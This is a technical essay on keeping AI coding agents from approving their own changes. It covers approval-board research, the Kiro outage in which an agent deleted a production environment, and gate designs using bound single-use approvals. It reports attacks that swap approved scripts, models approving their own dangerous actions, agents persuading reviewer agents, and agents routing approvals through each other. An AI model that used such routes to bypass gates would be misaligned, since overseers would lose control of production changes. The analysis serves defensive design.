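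So a fresh examination can be enough, and the premise should allow for it. The example supports little else, because the reviewing instance had a separate task and had not written the code, unlike an agent that approves what it has just finished. We also can't tell from one developer's account how many flaws both instances missed. The developer adds that most plans are still missing something after the agents approve them.

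Overruling needs an exception for emergencies, like the one in the EU's Article 17. An override does little harm if someone other than the proposer authorises it and others can see later that it happened, but a great deal if the proposer can use it alone, as when a script at Bashi AI briefly set the required approvals to zero.

The overruling condition also makes the second premise true almost by definition. An agent that refuses its own change at noon can approve it at one o'clock, so the refusal doesn't bind it. An organisation could make the refusal binding by sending every change the agent rejects to a person, and that might be sensible. But the agent would still approve its own work whenever it raised no objection.

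An agent can catch real mistakes by taking a second look at its own work, but it would catch the same mistakes if it did so before opening the pull request and had no authority to approve anything. Letting it approve the change therefore adds no protection, only an entry in the log. That entry could even do harm if colleagues read an approved change less carefully than an unapproved one.

### DORA's evidence on approval boards

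The argument so far assumes that independent approval was protecting production. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google and unrelated to the EU act with the same initials, has produced substantial evidence that review boards, at least, were not.

DORA surveys people who work in software about how their organisation works and how well it delivers software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) reports more than 30,000 responses over five years. The main measures are how long a change takes to reach production, how often the team deploys, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail. DORA then looks for practices associated with good or bad results.

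In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed the surveys from 2014 to 2017. In the passage that Octopus Deploy quotes, they report that approval by an external body, such as a manager or a board, correlated with slower delivery, less frequent deployment and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams that reported peer review or no approval process performed better than teams with external approval.

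DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) returned to the question with two new composite measures. One captured a heavyweight process, in which an outside board or a senior manager must approve significant changes. The other captured a lightweight process that team members clearly understand. Respondents with the heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the elite. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the report has heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research. Read literally, that would mean fewer failures, but the next paragraph contradicts it, so it is presumably a slip.)

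DORA also found support for the idea that extra approvals could make failures worse by slowing the process down. Teams then release larger batches less often, and larger batches have more impact on production. The FCA's data are consistent with this, since firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

The survey design leaves room for doubt. Waiting for a board almost by definition lengthens the time a change takes to reach production, so any score that includes that time will count against organisations with boards. Octopus Deploy and DORA also both point out that organisations tend to add approvals after a run of failures. Some boards in the data may therefore exist because performance was already poor, which would make boards look worse than they are.

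DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still cites the 2019 report for this finding, and Octopus Deploy's *Continuous Delivery Office Hours E6* notes that streamlined approval is part of DORA's core model of software delivery. The guidance cites no newer test, so the evidence comes from teams of people, before agents could write and approve many changes.

DORA concludes that the finding counts only against slow and distant committees, not against independent review. It agrees that no individual should control a process from end to end, and it recommends that somebody else on the team approve every change, with a log of who wrote it and who approved it. It also suggests automatic limits, such as a check that blocks any change that would raise storage costs past a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. It would keep the board for coordinating teams and for business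 decisions that need senior sign-off, such as whether to accept more risk to release sooner.

Apart from delay, DORA's main complaint about boards as a way to catch errors is that people so far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A distant board can refuse a change, and the proposer usually can't overrule it, but the board has little basis for judging it, so the argument's premises imply that such a gate will protect very little. The FCA likewise found that firms with fewer incidents from failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand the possible effects.

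Forrester reads *Accelerate* as a comparison of centralised and decentralised approval, not a test of whether to have a change process at all. In Forrester's own research, sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, whereas effective change management correlated strongly with availability. Forrester's reading seems a little too reassuring for an engineer defending a board, because the teams with no approval process also did well.

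DORA's survey results give an organisation good reason to replace its review committee with a colleague of the author, but much weaker reason to let the author approve the change. Supporters of self-approval could argue that if approval works better the closer it is to the work, the agent that wrote the change should approve it. The agent also answers in seconds, so there is no queue and no reason for batches to grow. This argument has some force for catching errors, because the surveys do not show how much a colleague's approval reduces failures when a team already has good tests and monitoring. But teams without a formal approval process may still discuss risky changes, and the surveys did not measure how many did. The reported results also do not cover fraud, conflicts of interest, or whether anyone could later explain why a change went ahead.

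### The Cost Explorer outage

An approver's distance from a change matters only if the change reaches an approver. In December 2025, a change at AWS apparently reached no approver. It affected Cost Explorer, the tool customers use to track their AWS spending.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. It said engineers let Kiro make changes to the system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

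Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and no customers contacted it about the event. It also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". AWS said in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the published rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

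The two sides also disagree about a second event. Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees linked an earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon first responded that this event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then explained that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. These replies are compatible, and Amazon doesn't deny in any of them that an event took place.

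The dispute over the Cost Explorer outage is largely about what to call the cause. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, though it called this "a coincidence", and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. It has not said outright that nobody else had to approve the change, but it made peer review mandatory afterwards, which suggests that review was not mandatory before, at least for this kind of access.

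On these facts, the outage is a case of a bypassed gate rather than self-approval, because there seems to have been no approval step to misuse. The operator's permissions gave direct access to production. Amazon is right, at least, that a script or a tired engineer with the same permissions could have made the same change.

Kiro's default setting, which makes the agent ask for authorisation, complicates this slightly. If it was on, the engineer authorised the deletion. None of the accounts establishes whether that happened, and a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Even if the engineer did authorise the deletion, they had also set the agent to work, and so count as a proposer of the change. It would have been self-approval if AWS had treated their authorisation as the required second approval, but nothing in the reports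 suggests that it did.

Bypassed review and self-approval need different fixes. A company where changes can bypass review has to remove the permissions that allow it or require review before anyone uses them. Amazon says it now requires that review. Self-approval happens within the review process, so fixing it means changing who can approve. Amazon's fix would do little if another agent session controlled by the same engineer could supply the peer review. A second engineer might well have asked how long the environment would take to rebuild, though nobody can know whether the question would have prevented the outage.

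### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A few weeks later, a similar dispute arose over Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal meeting document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

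The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that Amazon denied the rule existed. In its own post, Amazon said that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

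Amazon gave a different account in its post, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

The evidence for a broader measure is better. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, wrote in an internal document that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, says the measure covers roughly 335 systems, all of which can directly affect customers. This needn't contradict Amazon's denial, because extra checks on a critical system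 can apply to everyone who changes it, with or without AI.

Checks of that kind are also easier to enforce. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes works only if somebody can tell which changes are AI-assisted, and neither of the engineers Manji surveyed was confident that they could. Such a rule might not have applied to the wiki incident, since an engineer acted and the AI tool only gave advice. A reviewer who knew the wiki was out of date could have caught the mistake without knowing an AI tool had been involved.

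## Designs that keep proposing, approving and executing apart

An agent that can open a pull request, approve it, edit the gate's settings and start the deployment can deploy a change without anyone else's agreement, regardless of company policy. Sessions on the technical lead's account at Bashi AI could do all of this. To separate these powers, an organisation has to decide which account each agent uses, whose approval counts, who can change the rules, which program carries out a change, and where the record goes.

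### Identities

Designs usually start by giving each agent its own account. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines. Each agent gets short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task needs. The log can then show that the agent, not the engineer who started it, submitted a request. An administrator can disable one agent without locking out anyone else, and the platform can apply rules to agents alone, which it can't do while agents and people share a login.

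Separate accounts can let users get around their own permissions. If a junior engineer may not restart the payment service but the company's operations agent may, the engineer can ask the agent to do it. Security engineers call the agent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Podala Narasimha proposes a token that names both the user and the agent, so that a request succeeds only if both have permission.

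Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a simpler arrangement in a data service she runs. Requests use the caller's identity, so an agent never gains authority that its user lacks, and the log records that person. Some requests fail because the caller is missing a permission that a shared service account would have had. Her service can't change any data, which makes this fairly safe. The arrangement would be a poor fit for approvals, because logs that named only the person made the decisions at Bashi AI impossible to trace.

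### Whose approval counts

An agent with its own account can still submit an approval. To reserve approvals for people, an organisation can make approval depend on something no agent process can use, such as a hardware key that a person has to touch. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built a related rule into *L3M*, a system for running agents that they developed at Amazon. An agent may edit a build script, but only a person can run the command that "blesses" it, and the system stores the blessing where no agent session can write. The agent can't supply the approval even if it has concluded, or a malicious web page has persuaded it, that approval is a formality. The drawback is that work stops until a person answers, and work that runs overnight needs a default answer, which in L3M is no.

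Code-owner rules are a more selective version that many teams already have. A GitHub repository can contain a file that assigns owners to folders, and branch protection can require an owner's approval for any change to the files they own. If the database team owns the migrations folder and no agents are listed as owners, a migration can't be merged until someone from that team approves it, even if a reviewer agent already has. Agents' approvals can count in other folders, so people can focus on changes where mistakes would be serious.

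The rule compares accounts, though, so it fails if an agent session is logged in as an owner. The list of owners also needs a human owner. Otherwise one agent could propose adding itself, a second could approve, and the merge would make the first an owner. And if three people own a folder that forty agents want to change, changes will wait in the kind of slow queue that DORA found with review boards, although these approvers at least know the code.

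### Settings, execution and the log

These designs fail if an agent can edit the rules, as agent sessions did at Bashi AI. L3M keeps the record of what an agent may do in a place the agent never writes to. Podala Narasimha similarly wants a central platform team to own the settings that connect an agent's identity to its cloud permissions, so that an agent that controls its own part of the cluster can't use that control to widen its access.

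Indirect routes to the settings need closing too. Many companies keep their settings in a repository and have a program apply them automatically, so an agent that can merge into that repository can change the settings without opening the settings page. The main drawback of these restrictions is that someone with administrator rights has to be available in an emergency.

An executor is a separate program that carries out only approved changes and is the only one with production credentials. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, agents have no network route to the interface that controls the cluster. They send requests to a gateway, which checks both the tool and its arguments, because "scale this service to five copies" and "scale this service to zero" use the same tool. Tool servers that hold the credentials then make the call, and the cluster checks it again, which works even if an agent steals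 a credential and bypasses the gateway.

The paper's sample rule applies only to the agents' own identities. In the full architecture, the tool servers make the ordinary calls under their own identities, and the rule covers those too. If someone copied the sample without extending it to the tool servers, the rule would not apply to most requests.

With an executor in place, the engineer in the Kiro incident would have had no direct production access to pass on to an agent. But engineers can no longer make quick fixes from their own terminals, someone has to maintain the executor, and its credentials become the most valuable ones for an attacker to steal.

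The auditor, which can be a person or a program, compares what happened with what people approved, and it needs a log that agents can't rewrite. Logs commonly include a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) uses such chains for the version histories of documents that agents read. A chain reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and it can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute the chain, so the auditor should keep its own copy elsewhere.

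### Binding an approval to one change

When the approver and executor are separate, the approval passed between them is more secure if it includes a cryptographic hash of the exact content approved. If the approval identified the change only by its number, such as "change 412", anyone who could edit that change afterwards would control what runs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a sound function such as SHA-256.

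The procedure runs like this:

1. The proposer submits the finished change.
2. The gate computes the fingerprint *h* of its bytes and shows the change to the approver.
3. The approver says yes with a credential that the proposer lacks. This creates an approval record *a*, which contains *h*, the system that the change is for, and an expiry time *e*.
4. Just before running anything, the executor computes the fingerprint of the bytes in front of it and compares it with *h*. It also checks the target, the clock and its own list *U* of approvals already used.
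5. If everything matches, it adds *a* to the list and runs exactly those bytes.

For a change with bytes *c* at time *t*, on the right target, the executor may proceed only if

H(c) = h ∧ t < e ∧ a ∉ U

Without the fingerprint, an agent can win approval for a harmless script and then swap in another. Jing (2026) built a system of this kind in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, but its first implementation allowed such swaps because it checked a fingerprint of the declared intention and not of the file that would run. In an end-to-end test of seven variants of the swap, two deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. In a wider set of 31 attacks on the approval step, having the executor recheck the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but three still got through.

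The swap can be innocent, as when an author pushes a small correction after the approval. A gate like Bashi AI's, which cancels approvals when that happens, protects the change only until it is merged. A bound approval extends that protection until the change is executed.

If an approval works more than once, an agent can repeat a change that was only meant to run once. A script that deletes the oldest backup may be fine to run on the day somebody approves it, but ruinous if an agent runs it every night for a month. One of Jing's later versions had this flaw and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, compared with 100% once approvals were single-use. Jing also made the executor record the use itself, because a separate reporting step could fail and leave the approval live. It is safer to record the use before running the change, because a crash between the two steps then only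 wastes an approval, whereas in the reverse order the change may run twice.

Expiry guards against changes in the surrounding system, which the fingerprint can't detect. A script that removes unused accounts may be correct on Monday but wrong on Friday, even though the script hasn't changed, because a new product has started using those accounts. In Podala Narasimha's design, an approval covers one call with its exact arguments, and it expires. A short expiry means asking people again, and a long one allows more time for circumstances to change, so the right length depends on how quickly the surrounding system changes.

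L3M's blessing has only the first of these properties. It covers the build script, the files the script includes and the scripts it calls. Any edit to these withdraws the blessing, but an unchanged script can run repeatedly. That seems reasonable for builds, which people repeat constantly, but too loose for a change to production data. The design also shows how much the fingerprint has to cover. If an approved script downloads another file when it runs, the approver has agreed to whatever that file contains at that time.

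### What Jing measured

Jing's paper, from September 2026, is the most detailed test of these designs so far. In its architecture, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person for approval. An executor rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so it returns the same decision for the same request whichever model the planner uses.

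Jing wrote 313 test cases for it: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to slip something dangerous past the rules, 31 attacks on the approval step, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. The headline result covers 117 of the 122 attempts to get past the rules, leaving out five that could not have run on any set-up. With no controls, 98.3% of the 117 got through, compared with 7.7% (nine attempts) with all controls switched on.

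A good part of the protection came from the operating-system sandbox, which limits what a program can touch on the machine, however the command is worded. Of the 115 attempts that had got through, the gate's text rules alone stopped 64 and the rest of the architecture stopped another 15. The sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. Jing reports the results with and without the sandbox separately, so that the architecture isn't credited with what the sandbox stopped. The executor's fingerprint check made no difference to these cases, because none of them involved altering a change after its approval.

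The 7.7% also counts actions that the system permitted, and Jing mostly predicted these with a model of the sandbox instead of running them. When Jing ran 94 of the attempts against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The model had also predicted five successes among the 94, but none of them was among the five that happened, so the match between the totals is partly luck. A paired test of 88 attempts, each run with and without the sandbox, gives firmer evidence. The sandbox refused 45 attempts that went through when it was off, and no attempt went through only when it was on.

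The system wrongly refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing traces these refusals to the gate and the sandbox having different lists of folders the agent could write to, so the sandbox blocked writes that the gate had approved. That sounds fixable, but it would frustrate users whose approved work kept failing.

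For comparison, Jing tested models given only an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each ruled on 150 cases, five times per case. Overall, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

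The 78.1% is good evidence about agents that approve their own requests, but it likely overstates how often these models would go ahead if a person answered those requests. Jing's headline figures count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone will grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on dangerous operations permitted, even though it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. Some of the 78.1% are therefore probably cases in which a model asked, as instructed, and nobody was there to answer. The 7.7% for the four-role system uses the same convention, so it doesn't depend on any human judgement.

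Running the tests exposed four bugs that reading the design had not. One made the system refuse some requests it should have considered, so it looked safer than it was. Another affected the log, which was complete when Jing tested one action at a time but silently lost 9.66% of its entries with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight. Making the programs take turns fixed this, with about 4.5 times the overhead per entry. A company with dozens of agents should probably test its audit log under load before an auditor relies on it.

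All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher, Jing, who designed the system, wrote the attacks and scored the results on a single Windows machine. Jing froze the test cases before evaluating any version, which makes the results more credible, but then used those results to repair the system. Attacks that hadn't guided the repairs would probably succeed more than 7.7% of the time.

### What an agent may do without asking

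If every action needed a bound, single-use approval, people would do nothing but approve. Podala Narasimha proposes to vary the requirement by the kind of action and by where it happens (staging is a rehearsal copy of production):

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, by pull request or trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges |
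| Change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | A person approves |
| Delete | A person approves | A person approves | Refused |

Under the rule in the last cell, the agent can't make the deletion itself and must instead propose it in a pull request. Once a person merges the request, a deployment program makes the deletion. Podala Narasimha hasn't tested the scheme, reports no measurements, and acknowledges that people may tire of approving requests.

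L3M sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them. An agent may edit files freely because the system saves the old version first. It may also take some steps that nobody can undo, such as sending code to another repository, if a person named that destination in advance. Everything else goes to review by default.

L3M's rule for granting permissions is more unusual. Agents can create other agents, but they can pass on only authority they already hold. The system refuses requests for more, and no agent can grant itself anything. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that also lets people prove mathematical statements about their code, and they proved this rule for permissions granted when one agent creates another. They note that the proofs cover individual checks, not the whole running system. The rule also doesn't help if a person gives one agent a dangerous combination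 of permissions at the start.

These two schemes would work well together. The Kubernetes table helps a person decide what to grant, but by itself it doesn't stop an agent from creating a helper with wider powers. L3M's rule prevents that, but it doesn't specify whether production needs more care than development.

Jarmak argues that a good record with one kind of action shouldn't count toward another, since hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a password that other systems depend on. She also argues that irreversible actions with wide effects should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record.

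We have a rough idea of how much such limits reduce what an agent can do. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. With unrestricted commands and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. When the agent had only tools whose effects could be undone or were limited in advance, that fell to 27.0%. The same model in Claude Code, with every permission check off, solved 59.5%, though L3M's developers hadn't tuned it and part of that gap has nothing to do with permissions. Losing a third of the solved tasks is a lot for an agent that tidies documentation, but perhaps acceptable for one with access to customer data.

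### A queue that could not stop anything

Jarmak built an approval queue into her own system to keep certain decisions for people. When she audited it, she found that missing components let scripts bypass the human approval step. The system also assembled commands without validating them, so even if a reviewer read every item in the queue carefully, the command that ran might not match the proposal they had reviewed.

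Another of her safeguards was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug. It depended on a program that was missing from one environment, so it blocked nothing there, which engineers call failing open. A gate that fails closed would have refused every change, which is safer and much more likely to be noticed. Even a system designed to fail closed doesn't always do so. In Jing's tests with deliberate faults, the measured rate of failing closed was 87.5%.

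These two cases come from one practitioner, who doesn't claim to know how common they are. But her remedy takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if they are rare. It is to break each thing the gate depends on, one at a time, in a test environment. The tests are to reject a change, let a request time out, edit a change after its approval, present an old approval, and try every other route to production. If a rejected change runs by any route, the queue records reviewers' decisions but doesn't enforce them.

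### Dropping a column

Suppose an agent is tidying a shop's code, finds that nothing in the repository uses the gift-message column of the orders table, and proposes to drop it. The migration and its reversal are each one line long, but the reversal brings the column back empty. A test that applies the migration and then reverses it could easily pass even though the messages are permanently lost.

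The agent works under its own account, which can open pull requests but can't log in to the production database. The pull request names both the agent and the engineer who asked for the cleanup, and her approval doesn't count because she is also a proposer. A reviewer agent confirms that no code mentions the column and approves the change. But the database team owns the migrations folder, so the pull request can't merge until that team approves it too.

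A member of that team knows that the warehouse prints its packing slips with a query that somebody typed into a reporting tool years ago. The query isn't in any repository, so neither agent could have found it there. He refuses to approve the migration. The agent can't change the gate's settings to bypass him, so it revises the migration to copy the messages into an archive table first, and to stop if any order from the past month contains a gift message. The shop moves gift messages to a new system, and the warehouse changes its query.

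A month after the last message in the old column, he tests the new version forwards and backwards on a recent copy of the real data, as Jarmak suggests for migrations. Then he approves it with his hardware key. The approval contains the file's fingerprint, names the production database and expires at 4 a.m. on Sunday.

On Saturday another agent session notices a second unused column and adds it to the same file. The file's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one, so the executor won't run it. Someone restores the approved version, and at three on Sunday the executor marks the approval as used and starts the migration. If the connection drops before the database confirms success, a person has to find out what happened and approve a new attempt, because the old approval can't be reused. On Monday the auditor compares the database's own record of structural changes with the list of used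 approvals. A missing column with no matching approval would mean that the change bypassed the executor.

Removing one column this way took two people, a rehearsal and more than a month. The effort would look absurd if the warehouse hadn't needed the column, and nobody could have known from the diff that it did. It seems sensible to keep the full procedure for changes that destroy data and let the agent's other cleanup go through faster.

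The published designs would each need some adapting for this case. Podala Narasimha's table blocks deletions in production, but the sample rules cover objects that Kubernetes manages. A command sent straight to a database bypasses the cluster's checks, so the database's own permissions must block it. L3M's nearest built-in tool, which runs commands on Amazon's Redshift data warehouse, is classed as irreversible and unlimited, so by default every call goes to review by another model. If that model classifies the call as safe and the first agent still proceeds, the column is deleted without human review.

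### When agents approve for one another

The main weakness in all these designs is that one agent can get approval from another. L3M's rule that no agent grants authority to itself is a real protection, but it doesn't prevent this.

Eisenach and colleagues tested such exchanges with Claude Opus 5 proposing commands and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewing them. The reviewer immediately called the command safe about two thirds of the time. When an objection led to a second round, in which the first agent could defend its command, the reviewer ended up calling it safe about nine times in ten. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands reached the point where a person would decide. The reviews increased model calls by about 85% and didn't measurably change how many tasks the agent solved.

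The figures would look much the same whether the reviewer was right to give way or the first agent was simply good at persuading it, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two. The reviewer may have been right, since these were benchmark tasks and most of the commands were probably harmless. The developers treat the review as an extra layer and rely on the permissions as the actual boundary.

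Jing quotes an analysis by the risk company Kovrr that people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Jing's experiment leaves out collusion between agents, so its 7.7% figure doesn't cover that risk. A bad change can also be approved without collusion if the second agent just accepts the first one's explanation, or shares its belief that a column is unused because the code doesn't mention it.

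L3M's inheritance rule stops an agent that lacks the power to approve from creating a helper that has it. But the rule doesn't help if a person gave a second agent that power on purpose, as a team does when it lets a reviewer agent's approval count. The log will then show two separate identities, a matching fingerprint and an approval used once and in time, even if both agents made the same mistake. Approval credentials that only people can use, or owner lists that exclude agents, would keep an agent's approval from counting, but changes would then have to wait for a person. A team that doesn't want to wait needs some evidence that its second agent would refuse the changes that its first agent gets wrong.

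## Whether an AI reviewer is independent of an AI author

A reviewer agent protects production only to the extent that it catches mistakes the author agent missed. It can have its own account, its own instructions and full freedom to refuse changes, and still add almost nothing if it overlooks the same mistakes as the author. Independence here depends on how much the two agents' errors differ.

### A formula for shared misses

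Take all the mistakes that could end up in a change. Let m1 be the share that the author agent fails to notice and leaves in the pull request, and m2 the share that the reviewer agent would fail to notice if it saw all of them. The share that both miss is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Here r is the correlation between the author's misses and the reviewer's. It is 0 if the author's misses don't help predict the reviewer's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same mistakes. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. The product m1·m2 is how often both would miss a mistake if their misses were unrelated, and the other term is how much more often they do because their misses are correlated.

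Suppose each agent misses 20% of mistakes:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Reviewer's miss rate on what the author missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The last column is the joint rate divided by the author's 20%. It matters most to a team because the reviewer never sees the mistakes that the author noticed and fixed. At r = 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80% of mistakes in general catches only 40% of those left in the pull request.

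An AI reviewer's average miss rate can understate how often it misses mistakes made by its own model family. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the mistakes people typically make but 50% of those its own model family makes. On a test set where three quarters of the mistakes come from people and the rest from that model family, its average miss rate is 20%. But if a team's agents use the same model family and write nearly all the code, the reviewer would miss close to 50% of the mistakes.

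A less skilled reviewer can also let fewer mistakes through if its misses are less correlated with the author's. If the author misses 20% of mistakes, a reviewer that misses 10% with a correlation of r = 0.4 lets 6.8% of all mistakes through, while one that misses 30% with r = 0 lets 6% through.

### Five ways to differ

Two agents can differ in the model they run on, the context they start from, the evidence they examine, their instructions and their incentives, but giving them separate accounts changes none of these.

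If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss its own mistakes. Suppose an agent adds an index to the orders table in PostgreSQL. Unless the statement includes the word CONCURRENTLY, PostgreSQL blocks writes to the table while it builds the index. A model that has seen thousands of examples without that word may leave it out as an author and not notice its absence as a reviewer. A different model might have learned to include it.

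Context is the text available to the model in a session. A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't inherit the author's assumption that the table is small unless the pull request's description repeats it.

A reviewer that checks the number of rows in the live table can catch the mistake even if it runs on the same model as the author. Instructions also matter, because a reviewer told to look for reasons to refuse a change will probably consider blocked writes sooner than one told only to confirm that the tests passed. An agent's incentives are the task it is trying to finish and the behaviour its training rewarded. An author agent finishes its task when the change merges, but a reviewer agent should be able to finish equally well by refusing the change.

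### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this question long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests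 on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests.

Some of the shared faults were easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

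Knight and Leveson considered several explanations for shared mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or compilers and tests may catch one-off mistakes most easily, leaving the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, review gates are less effective, because the reviewer usually sees a change after the tests have removed the one-off mistakes.

The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

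Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, 23 models and five agent products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, though a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

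Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between two programs' failures (r in the formula) for each pair of the 21 programs that failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same tests (r = 1) in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same product (65%) and 87 of the 158 pairs from different products (55%). These 121 matching pairs are not independent findings, since 16 programs with one fault in common would produce 120 identical pairs. Still, using different companies' products did not guarantee different mistakes.

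Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed on an average of 131 tests, compared with 387 for single programs, and the worst group failed on 419, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removes a fault that only one program in the group has, but not a fault that two share, because those two outvote the correct third. None of the admitted Codex programs failed any tests, so in this experiment a team would have done better by choosing Codex than by voting, if it had known to choose it.

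A broader experiment compared different models with repeated attempts by one model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 contest-style problems. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the corresponding figure was 24%.

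The single-model groups were still right more often overall (94% versus 91% for mixed groups), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests. A team choosing a reviewer faces the same trade-off between a more capable model and one that differs more from the author.

Changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary cases. The twelve models, which include GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are weaker than today's best, so the exact percentages are probably different for current models.

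These experiments measure mistakes in writing code. An agent may well recognise a fault in someone else's code that it would have made itself, as people spot other people's typing errors, so the mistakes of an author and a reviewer could be less correlated than those of two authors.

### Models as judges of other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the larger one, where random choice would give 13%.

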